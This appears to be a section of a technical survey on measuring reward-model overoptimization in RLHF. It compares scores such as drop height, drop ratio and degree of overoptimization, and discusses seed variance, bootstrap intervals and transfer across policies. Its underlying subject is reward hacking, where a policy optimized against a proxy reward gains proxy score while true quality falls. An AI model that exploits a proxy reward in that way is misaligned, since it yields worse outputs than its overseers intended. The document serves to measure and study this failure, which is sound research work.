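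They computed this every 300 training steps on 2,000 unseen instructions. The gap between the average curves narrowed with each round of retraining, which suggests that the reward models were becoming more accurate. In each round, the discrepancy between the distributions fell at first but rose again at high KL, most quickly in the first round. An area computed from the average curves would have reflected the improvement but could have missed some of the remaining mismatch.

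The discrepancy compares two collections of scores without matching them response by response, so a proxy that gave the right set of scores to the wrong responses would have a discrepancy near zero. Averaging the absolute error on each response would catch this case, but it would also count ordinary noise in the proxy as error.

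## Which other single-number scores have been used?

Researchers have also scored how far gold reward falls after its peak, and how much gold reward a policy loses by optimizing the proxy instead of gold reward. Unlike the gap area, most of these scores use only gold rewards, so doubling or shifting the proxy rewards doesn't change them.

### The height of the drop

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the normalized drop height, which is the highest true reward on the curve minus the true reward at the end of optimization. Their formula reverses the subtraction, which makes drops negative, but their text counts drops as positive.

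One score comes from work on small simulated worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, where an agent learns which way to move. A computer can find the best and worst possible policies exactly in worlds this small, so the score measures the drop in true reward on a scale where the worst policy has 0 and the best has 1. Nobody can compute these limits for a language model, but a researcher could divide the drop by the peak gain instead.

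The curve also has a well-defined end in a small world, where full optimization gives the best possible policy under the proxy. A language model's curve ends wherever the experimenter stops, so the drop depends on that choice. On the earlier best-of-n curve that peaks at 6.25 nats, the drop is 0.05 if the data stop at 9 nats and 0.45 if they stop at 16.

For each world, Karwowski and colleagues drew a true reward and an unrelated reward at random and blended them in different proportions to make ten proxies. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. That share depends on how many of the proxies were made close to the true reward.

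A policy can have a drop of zero and still be poor. Karwowski and colleagues tested a rule that stops training when moving the policy further adds too little proxy reward, given how much the proxy might differ from the true reward. The rule eliminated the drop in every case, but it often stopped too soon and lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of world. A useless reward model also has a drop of zero, since its gold curve is flat.

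Drop height is more informative than the peak gold score when optimizing against a reward model lowers the gold score from the start. The base policy is then the highest point on the curve, so the drop height equals the total loss in gold score. Gui and colleagues found three reward models harmful for writing code. All three have a peak gold score of zero, but drop height can tell them apart.

Karwowski and colleagues compared drop height with four other scores, each of which combines the part of the curve before the peak with the part after it:

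- the area under the curve before the peak, multiplied by the area after it
- the correlation between true reward and optimization before the peak, multiplied by the same correlation after it and weighted by where the peak lies
- the angles of straight lines fitted to the two parts, multiplied together
- the area between the curve and that of a policy trained on the true reward, again multiplied across the two parts

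They report that all five scores are highly correlated, and chose drop height because it is the simplest. However, they calculated the correlations only from curves whose drop came after 0.3 on an optimization scale from 0 to 1. This leaves out the proxies that fail earliest, for which the scores might disagree.

At least one of the published formulas also can't be the one actually used. The correlation and angle scores appear to replace negative values with zero, which would make them zero for every curve that falls steadily after its peak. The product of the two areas under the curve is larger when the decline is gentler.

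Rescaling the proxy doesn't change the drop height. In these experiments the policy maximizes the proxy plus a bonus for random behavior, so doubling the proxy has the same effect as halving the bonus. The policy passes through the same stages, so its highest and final true rewards stay the same. The four alternatives depend on where the peak lies on the optimization scale, and doubling the proxy would move a peak from 0.5 to 0.25. Karwowski and colleagues avoid this by also putting every proxy on a scale from 0 to 1.

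### The gain as a share of the achievable gain

The normalized drop ratio, from *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, compares two policies that start from the same base policy and use identical settings. Developers optimize one on the proxy and the other on the gold reward:

drop ratio = (gold gain from optimizing the proxy) / (gold gain from optimizing the gold reward)

The paper calls this ratio "regret", which usually refers to a loss, but here a higher value is better. A ratio of 1 means that using the proxy caused no loss, 0 means that the policy is no better than the base policy, and a negative ratio means that it is worse. The sentence below the paper's formula swaps the two policies, but the rest of the paper makes sense only with the definition given here.

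The ratio uses only the last point on the curve. If proxy and gold scores are jointly normal with correlation ρ, as in the earlier discussion of noise, the gain from choosing by the proxy is ρ times the gain from choosing by the gold reward, so the ratio equals ρ for every n. A ratio that falls as n grows therefore reflects something other than this kind of noise. However, the ratio does not show where the curve peaks. For the curve that peaks at 6.25 nats, and a gain of 1.3d from choosing by gold reward, the ratio is 0.62 at 1 nat, 0.38 at the peak and 0.31 at 9 nats.

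Rescaling the proxy can't change the ratio under best-of-n. It could change the ratio in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, since doubling the proxy has the same effect as halving the penalty, but the paper's main experiments set the penalty to zero.

Under best-of-n from a shared pool of responses, the ratio can't exceed 1, because choosing by gold reward always finds the best response in the pool. Under PPO it can exceed 1, because a run on the gold reward may not find the best policy. If that run gains little, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can take almost any value. The paper reports more extreme ratios for PPO than for best-of-n.

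The ratio also requires optimizing a policy on the gold reward, which is easy when the gold reward is a model but impractical when it comes from human judges.

### Does accuracy predict the drop ratio?

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* fine-tuned ten reward models from an 8B Llama 3 model on about 105,000 preference pairs, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each reward model then served as gold with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 proxy-gold pairs. This design saves optimization runs because the policy optimized on one reward model is the proxy-optimized policy in nine pairs and the gold-optimized policy in nine others.

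The prompts were 2,733 questions from RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs for testing reward models. For each pair of proxy and gold reward models, accuracy was the share of RewardBench comparisons on which both models scored the same response higher. The Spearman rank correlation between accuracy and the drop ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n with n = 1,280 and 0.61 for PPO.

The PPO correlation is unstable. In an appendix, the researchers varied the KL penalty with the same reward models, and the correlation without a penalty was 0.48 instead of 0.61. The paper doesn't explain the difference. A penalty of 0.05 raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.67, an increase not much larger than that difference. The 90 pairs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from only ten reward models.

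The correlation also depends on how varied the reward models are. It was much lower for ten reward models trained on different amounts of the same data than for a group ranging from 0.5B to 72B parameters. The experimenters suggest that the ten models were too similar in accuracy for their ranking to mean much.

They then looked for a better predictor than accuracy on single pairs, using five responses per prompt:

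| Predictor | Correlation with ratio, best-of-n | Correlation with ratio, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one pair per prompt | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy, all pairs among five responses | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Gain from best-of-5, relative to the best of the five | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Best rank-based measure | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Calibration error | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Using more responses helps a little, but the improvement is about the size of the variation between test sets. The best-of-5 gain is the drop ratio measured at n = 5, and it predicts the ratio at n = 1,280 no better than accuracy does. Results at small n are therefore of limited use for predicting results at large n.

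Calibration error measures whether the proxy's confidence matches how often it is correct. It hardly predicts the drop ratio, which makes sense because the ratio doesn't depend on the size of the proxy's scores. The gap area depends heavily on that size, so a reward model can do well on the drop ratio and badly on the gap area, or the reverse.

The choice of test pairs also matters. Accuracy predicted the ratio best when the pairs compared a middling response with a poor one for best-of-n, and a very good response with a middling one for PPO. The experimenters think this is because PPO moves the policy further, so it depends more on how the proxy ranks the best responses. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that errors on the best responses do most of their harm at high KL.

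### The ratio of gold reward to proxy reward

The same paper uses the ratio of gold to proxy reward, mentioned earlier, to examine how accuracy should relate to overoptimization. If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent normal noise, this ratio is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the gold reward, and accuracy determines it completely. The paper solves for the ratio numerically, but it also has a simple formula, cos²(π × accuracy). An accuracy of 75% gives a ratio of 0.50, and 90% gives 0.90.

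The measured reward models didn't all follow this relationship, and the gold curves suggest why. Gold reward hardly fell at high KL for any proxy when the gold model was the one trained on clean labels, but it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy when the gold model was the one trained with 15% of its labels flipped. Proxies of similar accuracy showed either pattern, depending on the gold model. The experimenters conclude that noise dominated with the clean-label gold model and that other Goodhart effects contributed with the flipped-label one.

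Doubling the proxy's scores halves this ratio, so the experimenters normalized the scores before computing it. If they divided each set of scores by its own standard deviation, the expected ratio is the square root of the theoretical one, or 0.71 instead of 0.50 at 75% accuracy. This step could account for some of the mismatch with the theory.

### The degree of overoptimization

Kim and colleagues defined a score that uses the whole curve. They call it the degree of overoptimization, γ, and compute it for best-of-n as follows:

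1. Generate 1,024 responses to each of 500 math problems.
2. For each n, let the proxy choose a response and record that response's gold score.
3. Do the same with the gold model choosing.
4. Fit the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues to both sets of points. Call the gold model's curve f and the proxy's curve g.
5. Divide the area between the two curves by the area under f.

The score is γ = ∫|f − g| dx / ∫f dx, where x is the square root of the KL divergence. The data end at a KL divergence of 5.9 nats, so the upper limit of the integrals should be x = √5.9 ≈ 2.4, but the paper gives it as the KL divergence itself.

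Both curves appear to use gold scores. The definition isn't explicit about this, but the appendix plots gold scores and the results fit this reading. The gold model has a γ of 0, and the weakest reward models have values close to 1. The gap area measures something different, since a useless reward model can score almost perfectly on it after recalibration. γ is closer to an average of the drop ratio along the curve. If the scores are jointly normal, the drop ratio is ρ and γ is 1 − ρ. Rescaling the proxy doesn't change γ.

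This invented example shows how these scores can disagree. Choosing by gold reward gains 1.3d. Choosing by reward model E gains d(1.2 − 0.3d), which peaks at 4 nats. Choosing by reward model F gains 0.35d, which never declines. Reward model G chooses at random. The data stop at 9 nats.

| Score | E | F | G | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak gold score | 1.20 | 1.05 | 0 | E |
| Drop height | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | F and G |
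| Drop ratio | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0 | F |
| Degree of overoptimization | 0.54 | 0.73 | 1.00 | E |

E has the higher gain at every KL up to 8 nats, and F overtakes it just before the end of the data. F therefore has the better drop ratio, but E has the better γ because γ covers the whole range.

### How well the degree of overoptimization predicts results

Kim and colleagues measured γ for 14 publicly available reward models and two policies. They computed two versions of γ, one with the strongest of these reward models as gold and one with the correctness of the final answer instead. With a policy specialized in math, the gold-model version ranged from 0.31 to 0.99, excluding the gold model itself, which scored 0.

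With the other policy, an 8B Llama 3 model, the two versions appear to be the same measurement on different scales. For 12 of the 13 reward models other than the gold one, the gold-model γ is 0.567 times the correctness γ, to within rounding. The paper doesn't mention this, but a likely explanation is that the same area was divided by two different totals. Only the results for the math policy can show whether the two versions agree.

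γ strongly predicted the share of correct answers under best-of-64. On the 500 problems used to measure γ this is no surprise, because the best-of-64 result is almost one of the points on the curve. The better tests are a second set of 390 problems from Chinese college entrance exams, where the relationship was also strong, and PPO, where r² was above 0.7. But the PPO policies trained from the math policy differed little, with between 26.0% and 30.2% of answers correct. The standard error of each figure is about 2 points.

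Measuring γ takes over 500,000 scores per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a test that would predict it with less computation. They tried 16 ways of building a benchmark from correct and incorrect responses. Benchmarks that predicted γ better generally also predicted PPO results better, but only up to a point. One benchmark had an r² close to 0.9 with γ but 0.74 with PPO results, while another that predicted γ less well had an r² above 0.83 with PPO results. They compare this to Goodhart's law and say that γ depends on choices such as the optimizer, so a benchmark built to match it perfectly might be valid only for one setting.

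The advice is sensible, but this evidence for it is weak because it comes from PPO runs with only nine or ten reward models per policy. With ten, the 95% interval around an r² of 0.74 runs from about 0.25 to 0.93, so the difference between the two benchmarks could easily be due to chance.

### Three numbers from short best-of-K curves

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, took a cheaper approach. They sampled 32 responses to each of 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, covering math, science, coding, general knowledge and following instructions. They plotted the share of correct answers that each reward model chose for every K from 1 to 32, where K is the same as n in best-of-n. They then summarized each curve in three ways:

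- **Maximum score:** the highest share of correct answers at any K.
- **End score:** the share at K = 32.
- **Squared error:** the squared difference between the chosen response and the best one available, averaged over every K.

The maximum score is the peak gold score, without the base policy's score subtracted. The end score equals the maximum if the curve never declines, and otherwise is lower by the drop height.

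Each response scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, so the squared error is 1 when the reward model misses an available correct answer and 0 otherwise. Its average is the average gap between the ideal curve and the actual one. It is related to γ, but it isn't divided by the ideal gain, and it weights every K equally. Half of its weight falls on K from 17 to 32, which covers only 1.9 to 2.5 nats.

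Rescaling the proxy doesn't change any of the three numbers, but their main limitation is that they cover only a short range of KL. Frick and colleagues consider 32 responses comparable to the KL reached in PPO, but that is 2.5 nats, far below the roughly 10 nats that OpenAI typically reached before quality fell. Some reward models decline even within this range, and on the coding problems many did worse as K approached 32. However, a reward model that fails at 6 nats would still score well on all three numbers.

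Frick and colleagues also checked whether the scores predict which models people prefer. They used nine reward models to build training data for an 8B Llama 3.1 policy, trained it with DPO, and collected 12,190 votes from users comparing the resulting models. Accuracy on human preference pairs predicted the votes best, ahead of the three curve summaries.

They suggest that the summaries may not matter for DPO, which learns from a fixed set of responses, but could be more useful for methods with a higher risk of overoptimization. The experiment didn't include such a method, so it can't settle this. The nine trained models were also hard to tell apart. Their ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, with 95% intervals of about ±10 points, and four were below the untrained policy's 1178.

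### The distance between score distributions

Wolf and colleagues tracked the discrepancy between proxy and gold score distributions during iterated training. Each measurement describes one checkpoint, so getting a single number per reward model requires choosing a KL divergence at which to measure the discrepancy.

Standardizing the scores keeps rescaling of the proxy from changing the discrepancy, but it also removes the average, which an overoptimization curve plots. If training raises every proxy score by 2 and lowers every gold score by 2, two distributions that had the same shape before still do, so the discrepancy is zero even though gold reward has fallen. The discrepancy can detect that proxy and gold scores are spread out differently, for example because the proxy gives many responses nearly the same high score, but only the average gold reward shows whether the policy has become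 worse.

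## How much do the scores change from one random seed to the next?

Two reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds can have equal accuracy on held-out comparisons but different overoptimization curves. Any score computed from a curve therefore varies with the seed. Some researchers report a standard deviation for the final gold reward or for win rates, but published measures of spread for peak KL, the gap area or the fitted coefficients are hard to find.

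### Five sources of chance

| Source | What differs between repeats |
|---|---|
| Preference sample | The prompts, response pairs and labels that the reward model learns from |
| Reward model seed | The reward model's starting weights and the order of its training examples |
| Policy training seed | The responses sampled during reinforcement learning, and so every later update |
| Test prompts | The prompts on which the experimenter measures gold reward |
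| Sampled responses | The answers the policy happens to write to those prompts |

Best-of-n trains no policy, so it removes the policy training seed, but the other four sources of variation remain. It also makes variation in the sampled responses easier to handle, because every reward model can choose from the same pool, and an unusually good pool helps them all.

Which sources of variation count as noise depends on the claim. For a developer deciding how far to optimize against a reward model that is already trained, only the policy seed, the test prompts and the responses matter. A researcher who claims that a training method produces better reward models also has to include the preference sample and the reward model seed. An interval that comes only from resampling prompts describes one particular reward model, and the score of a retrained copy could easily fall outside it.

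Fixing the random seeds doesn't show whether a result would hold under other seeds, and it may favor one algorithm over another. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) make these points in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, which examines how researchers compare game-playing algorithms from a handful of training runs. They add that a fixed seed may not make a run repeatable, because some computations on graphics processors are not deterministic.

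### Equal accuracy, different choices

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, showed how much reward models can differ when only the seed changes. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, using a different seed each time to set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each one five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and factually accurate news summaries.

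The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, with a standard deviation between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points depending on the task and model size. The 3B reward models for Reddit summaries, for example, averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

The reward models differed much more after optimization. Eisenstein and colleagues had each reward model choose the best of 64 summaries and the other reward models score its choice. The table below shows the average gain over a single random summary.

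| Reward model size | Scored by the model that chose | Scored by others with the same pretraining | Scored by others with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220M | 1.39 | 1.32 | 1.11 |
| 770M | 2.12 | 1.96 | 1.56 |
| 3B | 2.21 | 1.96 | 1.68 |

At 3B, reward models from other pretraining runs gave only 76% of the gain predicted by the reward model that selected the responses, and larger reward models did no better than small ones on this measure. Reward models that shared a pretraining run with the selecting model showed only 27% to 47% of the shortfall measured with models from other runs. Researchers who vary only the fine-tuning seed will therefore underestimate how much reward models can differ.

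Two 3B reward models from different pretraining runs picked the same summary out of 64 for 26% of prompts, compared with 43% for two from the same run and 1.6% by chance. During reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy every 2,000 steps and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, most of all when the KL penalty was weak.

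These results explain why scores should vary between seeds, but they don't show by how much. Two reward models can choose different summaries that are equally good, and then their gold curves would be the same. The paper reports the gold reward, which came from a larger reward model, only as averages over the individual reward models, with no spread.

Few researchers can afford to repeat pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues have released their 15 pretrained models, so others can at least measure how much the scores vary with the pretraining seed in models of up to 3 billion parameters.

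### How many seeds studies use, and what spread they report

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the setup of Gao and colleagues with openly available models and trained five copies of each reward model on the same preference data. The seed changed only the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples, so the spread between copies does not include variation from using different preference data or a different pretraining seed.

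Copies of a reward model trained with different random seeds had different overoptimization curves. With 44M reward models and noise-free labels, some best-of-n curves declined and others didn't. The copy with the highest validation loss showed no overoptimization, while some copies with lower loss did, so validation loss could not have identified the robust ones. The copies also disagreed more as optimization continued. When Coste and colleagues trained a policy on the average score of five copies, the variance among their scores grew to between two and three times its initial size. It grew by only about 20% when they trained on labels with 25% noise and penalized the policy for responses on which the copies disagreed.

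Variation between seeds bears on Gao and colleagues' idea that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimization. They support it with a plot of validation loss against gold reward at n = 1,000, for reward models of many sizes trained on different amounts of data. They note that most points are averages over several seeds, but they don't give the number of seeds or the spread for any score. Validation loss could predict average gold reward well across such a wide range of models and still be useless for choosing between copies of one model that differ only in seed.

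Coste and colleagues use the final gold score as their summary figure, taken at n = 12,500 (about 8.4 nats) or after 3,000 steps of PPO (6,000 for their largest reward model). This score depends on both the height of the peak and any decline after it, so it isn't comparable with a peak gold score from another paper. Agarwal and colleagues found that this kind of mismatch can be larger than the real difference between methods. On 26 Atari games, they evaluated an algorithm called DER under the protocol used for its rival CURL, which takes a maximum, and DER scored far above CURL's published results. Their own comparison strongly supported DER being better.

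Coste and colleagues averaged their main PPO plot over three policy seeds and showed the standard deviation. They used one policy seed for their other PPO plots because they had seen little variance, though they still averaged over the five reward models when these were optimized separately. The variance they saw was presumably between policies trained against the same reward model.

Their comparison of final policies gives a rough idea of the effect of the reward model seed. They compared each policy trained on several reward models together against five policies trained on one reward model each. The standard deviation of the win rate across those five opponents was about 1 percentage point for best-of-n and 3 to 4 points for PPO. Best-of-n may vary less partly because its answers come from a shared pool, so two reward models sometimes choose the same answer.

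In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues described three to ten runs as prevalent, and more recent work doesn't necessarily use more. Laidlaw and colleagues, who compared KL and χ² penalties, used five. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained robot policies against reward models that score camera images, with one to eight training runs per objective. It is only one paper in a neighboring field, so it can't establish what is typical.

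Luo and colleagues also publish their results run by run. In one experiment, the initial policy opened the correct drawer in 118 of 512 attempts. After each of five separate training runs against the same reward model, it did so in between 150 and 172. The average gain was 8.4 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points across runs, which is no more variation than chance would produce in 512 independent attempts. A single run would have been enough to detect this gain. But training also made the robot open the wrong drawer more often, and that increase was clearly above zero in only three of the five runs, so a researcher with one run would have had a 40% chance of an inconclusive result.

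### Two errors that hide the variation

Reported standard errors for α and β often come from a regression that fits the formula to a single curve. These errors are usually too small, because ordinary regression treats the points as independent, while best-of-n points from one pool of responses share most of their noise.

Suppose an experimenter fits a flat line to ten points whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.9. The points move up and down together, so they scatter little around the line. The standard error from the regression is about 0.10 times a single point's standard error, but the true value is 0.95 times, more than nine times as large. Adding points makes the underestimate worse. The experimenter can compute the gold score at every n from the same pool of responses, so using ten times as many points would cut the calculated error to about a third without adding any responses.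 Checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run have a similar problem, since each one continues from the last.

The regression's error also doesn't include differences between seeds. If every seed's curve follows the formula exactly but α differs between seeds by 0.1, a fit to one seed's curve is perfect and its error is zero. The simplest fix is to fit each seed's curve separately and report the standard deviation of the coefficients across seeds.

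Another error is to average the curves over seeds and treat the peak of the averaged curve as the average of the individual peaks. Suppose the curves from two seeds follow the best-of-n formula and both peak at a gain of 1.0, one at 2.25 nats and the other at 9 nats.

| | Peak gold score | Peak KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| Seed 2 | 1.00 | 9.00 |
| Average of the two peaks | 1.00 | 5.63 |
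| Peak of the averaged curve | 0.90 | 3.24 |

The averaged curve is lower because at 3.24 nats seed 1 is already past its peak and seed 2 hasn't reached its peak yet. An averaged curve can never peak higher than the average of the individual peaks. Averaging also hides differences between the individual curves, so a mild average decline might come from one seed that collapses and four that don't decline at all. Averaging α and β and then calculating the peak gives the same result as averaging the curves, because the formula is linear in both coefficients.

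Both numbers are meaningful. The average of the peaks is the expected gain for a developer who monitors true quality and stops each run at its own best point, while the peak of the averaged curve is the expected gain for one who stops every run at the same KL budget. An experimenter should say which one a table contains.

In reinforcement learning, runs with different seeds reach different KL divergences after the same number of steps, so averaging them at equal KL requires interpolating between checkpoints. Past the KL where the shortest run ends, the average covers fewer seeds and can jump for that reason alone, so it is best to stop the averaged curve there.

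### Resampling seeds and prompts

A bootstrap can include several sources of chance at once. To compare two reward models, or two ways of training them, the experimenter first trains several seeds of each and measures all of them on the same test prompts. The procedure is then:

1. For each of the two, draw seeds at random with replacement, as many as there were originally.
2. Draw test prompts with replacement, and use this one set of prompts for both sides and every seed.
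3. Recompute the curve for each drawn seed, read off its score, and average the scores on each side.
4. Record the difference between the two averages.
5. Repeat thousands of times.
6. Report the middle 95% of the differences, and the share of repeats in which the ranking flips.

Luo and colleagues do essentially this, with 20,000 repeats. They resample training runs separately for each objective but use the same resampled test conditions for both, so a hard set of conditions affects both objectives equally.

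An interval computed across seeds reflects only what the experimenter varied between them. If every seed's reward model trained on the same comparisons, the interval leaves out the variation that comes from sampling the preference data. In a synthetic setup, it is easy to give each seed fresh comparisons because the gold model supplies the labels. With human data, the experimenter can train on separate subsets, but each reward model then has less data and will probably score lower.

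Resampling also doesn't remove the upward bias of a measured peak. The experimenter can avoid this bias by splitting the prompts as described earlier and resampling within each half.

A bootstrap over a handful of seeds gives intervals that are too narrow. With three seeds, the 95% interval for the average runs from the lowest score to the highest, because one resample in 27 (about 3.7%) consists of the lowest seed three times, and the interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end. If scores are spread symmetrically around the true average, all three fall on the same side of it one time in four, so the interval contains the true average only 75% of the time. For normally distributed scores, it contains the true average about 85% of the time with five seeds, 90% with ten and 93% with twenty.

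Experiments support this. Agarwal and colleagues trained an algorithm 200 times on each of 26 Atari games and checked how often intervals from smaller sets of runs contained the result for all 200. Bootstrap intervals were accurate with about ten or more runs per game but too narrow with three. The researchers resampled runs within each game and combined the games, so ten runs per game gave 260 scores. They warn that the method is less useful for a single task, and comparing two overoptimization curves is closer to that case. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 guide, gives an example with one algorithm in one small simulated environment that needed about 20 runs for accurate bootstrap intervals and 30 for an accurate average.

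With fewer than ten seeds, an interval based on the t-distribution is safer. It extends 4.3 standard errors on each side of the average for three seeds and 2.8 for five, compared with about 2 for a large sample. Suppose five seeds of reward model A have invented peak gold scores of 1.30, 1.10, 1.25, 0.90 and 1.20, and five seeds of B have 1.05, 1.00, 1.15, 0.85 and 0.95. A's average is higher by 0.15, but the t-interval for the difference runs from −0.05 to 0.35, so B could still be as good as A. This is true even though the ranking flips in only about 3% of repeats when the experimenter resamples only the seeds.

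The share of flips describes how certain the ranking of the averages is. Agarwal and colleagues recommend also reporting the probability of improvement, which is how often a random seed of A would beat a random seed of B. If A's average is higher by one standard deviation and scores are normally distributed, this probability is 76%. More seeds would make the ranking more certain but wouldn't change this probability. The probability of improvement is more relevant to a developer who will train a reward model only once.

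### How many seeds are enough?

The number of seeds needed depends on the difference to be detected, Δ, relative to the standard deviation between seeds, σ. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of seeds per reward model is about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/Δ)² ≈ 16 × (σ/Δ)²

This gives 16 seeds for a difference of one standard deviation and 4 for a difference of two. The formula assumes that σ is known. In practice the experimenter estimates it from the same few seeds, and a t-test then needs slightly more:

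| Difference to detect | Seeds per model, σ known | Seeds per model, σ estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 4 | 6 |
| 1.5σ | 7 | 9 |
| 1σ | 16 | 17 |
| 0.5σ | 63 | 64 |

Studies with the usual number of seeds can therefore detect only large differences. Five seeds per model are enough to detect a difference of about two standard deviations, and three seeds are enough for about three standard deviations. For example, Laidlaw and colleagues' best χ² penalty had a 0.13 advantage over their best KL penalty. If that advantage is real, confirming it would take about 37 seeds per penalty, and they had five.

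Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting intervals rather than sorting results into significant and not significant. The calculation is still useful for planning, because it also estimates roughly how many seeds are needed for an interval narrow enough to be informative.

An experimenter can use fewer runs by training both reward models in each pair on the same preference sample. A lucky sample then raises both scores, and this shared effect cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, 8 pairs are enough instead of 16.

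The variance of an average score also depends on how the policy runs are divided among reward models. Suppose the reward model seed and the policy seed contribute equally to the variance of a score, and there is enough computing time for 15 policy runs. Averaging over five reward models with three policy runs each gives twice the variance of averaging over 15 reward models with one run each. With three runs per reward model, treating the 15 results as independent would make the standard error 29% too small in this example. Step 1 of the bootstrap should therefore draw reward models and keep all the policy runs that belong to each.

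Under best-of-n, extra seeds take relatively little compute. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on an A100 GPU to generate 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and score them, but those responses and their gold scores can be reused for every reward model. Each additional reward model needs only its own training and one scoring pass, so 16 seeds are realistic for small reward models. With reinforcement learning, every additional seed needs another policy training run.

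Estimating peak KL usually takes more seeds than estimating the peak gold score, because gold reward is nearly flat around its maximum. Some seeds may also not reach their peak during the experiment, which rules out a simple average. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of the results and averages the rest. With eight seeds, it can still be calculated when two peaks are unreached, provided that both lie above the peaks being averaged. But it also drops the two seeds that peak earliest, which a developer worried about a reward model failing early should look at first.

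## Do the scores carry over to another policy, optimizer or gold standard?

Every score comes from one policy, one optimizer and one gold model, and changing any of them can change the score. When Gao and colleagues replaced a 1.2B policy with a 6B one, the peak gold score fell, but peak KL and the gap between proxy and gold reward hardly changed. Scores that use KL divergence don't carry over from best-of-n to reinforcement learning. The effect of the gold model is the least certain, since most experiments use only one, usually another language model.

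### A different policy

Gao and colleagues optimized a 1.2B policy and a 6B policy against a 12M reward model, using both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. The 6B policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less, most visibly under best-of-n. They repeated the reinforcement learning runs with a 3B reward model and saw similar results.

The larger 6B policy did not peak at a much smaller KL divergence, as happens when the reward model shrinks, or learn faster from the same number of training steps, though they had thought it might do either. It moved less far in KL for the same number of steps. They tentatively explain this by treating reinforcement learning as a Bayesian update with the base policy as the prior. On this view, a larger policy only models the human demonstrations more accurately and doesn't put more pressure on the reward model.

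If the larger policy has a smaller gold gain but the same gap between proxy and gold, the reward model must have predicted a gain that was smaller by the same amount. Scores that use ratios can still change. For example, if the smaller policy has a proxy gain of 2.0 and a gold gain of 1.4, and the larger one has 1.6 and 1.0, the gap is 0.6 for both, but the ratio of gold to proxy gain falls from 0.70 to 0.63. In the fitted formulas, a lower peak at the same KL reduces α and β by the same proportion, so α/β carries over to the larger policy but the separate coefficients don't.

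This result is thin evidence for a general rule. Gao and colleagues tested two sizes from one model family and say a closer look might reveal trends they missed. Gold curves are also flat near the top, so peaks a nat or two apart can look the same on a plot. Wolf and colleagues still cite the result as part of their reason for using a single small policy.

In DPO and related methods, the policy's own probabilities serve as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model. Gao and colleagues had already found that larger reward models reduce overoptimization. This may explain why the 1B policy trained by Rafailov and colleagues declined early and reached much higher KL divergences than their larger ones under the same constraint. The smaller models also relied much more on response length as a sign of quality, which suggests that the difference came from their role as reward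 models rather than as policies.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested policies of 0.6B to 8B parameters on creative writing. Their reward models are judges that pick the better of two stories, either directly or after writing out their reasoning. The policies trained by online DPO, repeatedly writing pairs of new stories and learning from a judge's choices between them. The researchers then computed Elo ratings from a fixed 32B judge's comparisons of stories from different stages of training.

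In seven of eight matched settings, judges that answered directly led to a higher peak gold rating than judges that reasoned first. The exception involved the smallest policy, so the better type of judge may depend on the policy. The exception could also be due to chance, because the experimenters estimated uncertainty by resampling comparisons between stories, which leaves out variation between training runs.

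*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives more direct evidence that rankings depend on the policy. Across language models from the Pythia and Llama-3.2 families, different reward models gave the highest true reward for different language models. This may be partly because a policy learns faster when the reward varies more between responses. An accurate reward model that gives nearly uniform scores can therefore do worse within a fixed training budget, and in some cases even training on the true reward did worse than training on a proxy. Learning speed should affect a score taken after a fixed number of steps more than one computed from a whole curve against KL, because a slow policy has moved less far after those steps.

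### Gold units across policies

Comparing peak gold scores between policies requires a fixed unit. Dividing each policy's gold rewards by the standard deviation over its own responses gives each policy a different unit. For example, if the standard deviation is 2.0 in the gold model's raw units for a small policy and 1.5 for a large one, and their raw peak gains are 2.0 and 1.7, the rescaled gains are 1.00 and 1.13. The large policy then seems to gain more, although its raw gain is smaller.

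Gao and colleagues set the variance of the gold scores to one without saying which responses they used. The two policies start at different heights in their main reinforcement learning plot, which suggests a shared scale. Aouad and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by using a fixed reference deviation, but they test only one policy.

Reporting gains both in raw units and in standard deviations of gold reward can help show why policies differ. If proxy and gold scores are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the best-of-n gain in raw units is about 1.3ρσd, where σ is the standard deviation of gold reward over the policy's responses. A large policy might gain less because its responses vary less in quality, which lowers σ, or because the proxy ranks them less well, which lowers ρ. Dividing by σ leaves only the effect of ρ.

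The choice of unit for the gold score does not affect peak KL, the drop ratio or the degree of overoptimization. The unit cancels out of the last two because each divides one gold quantity by another.

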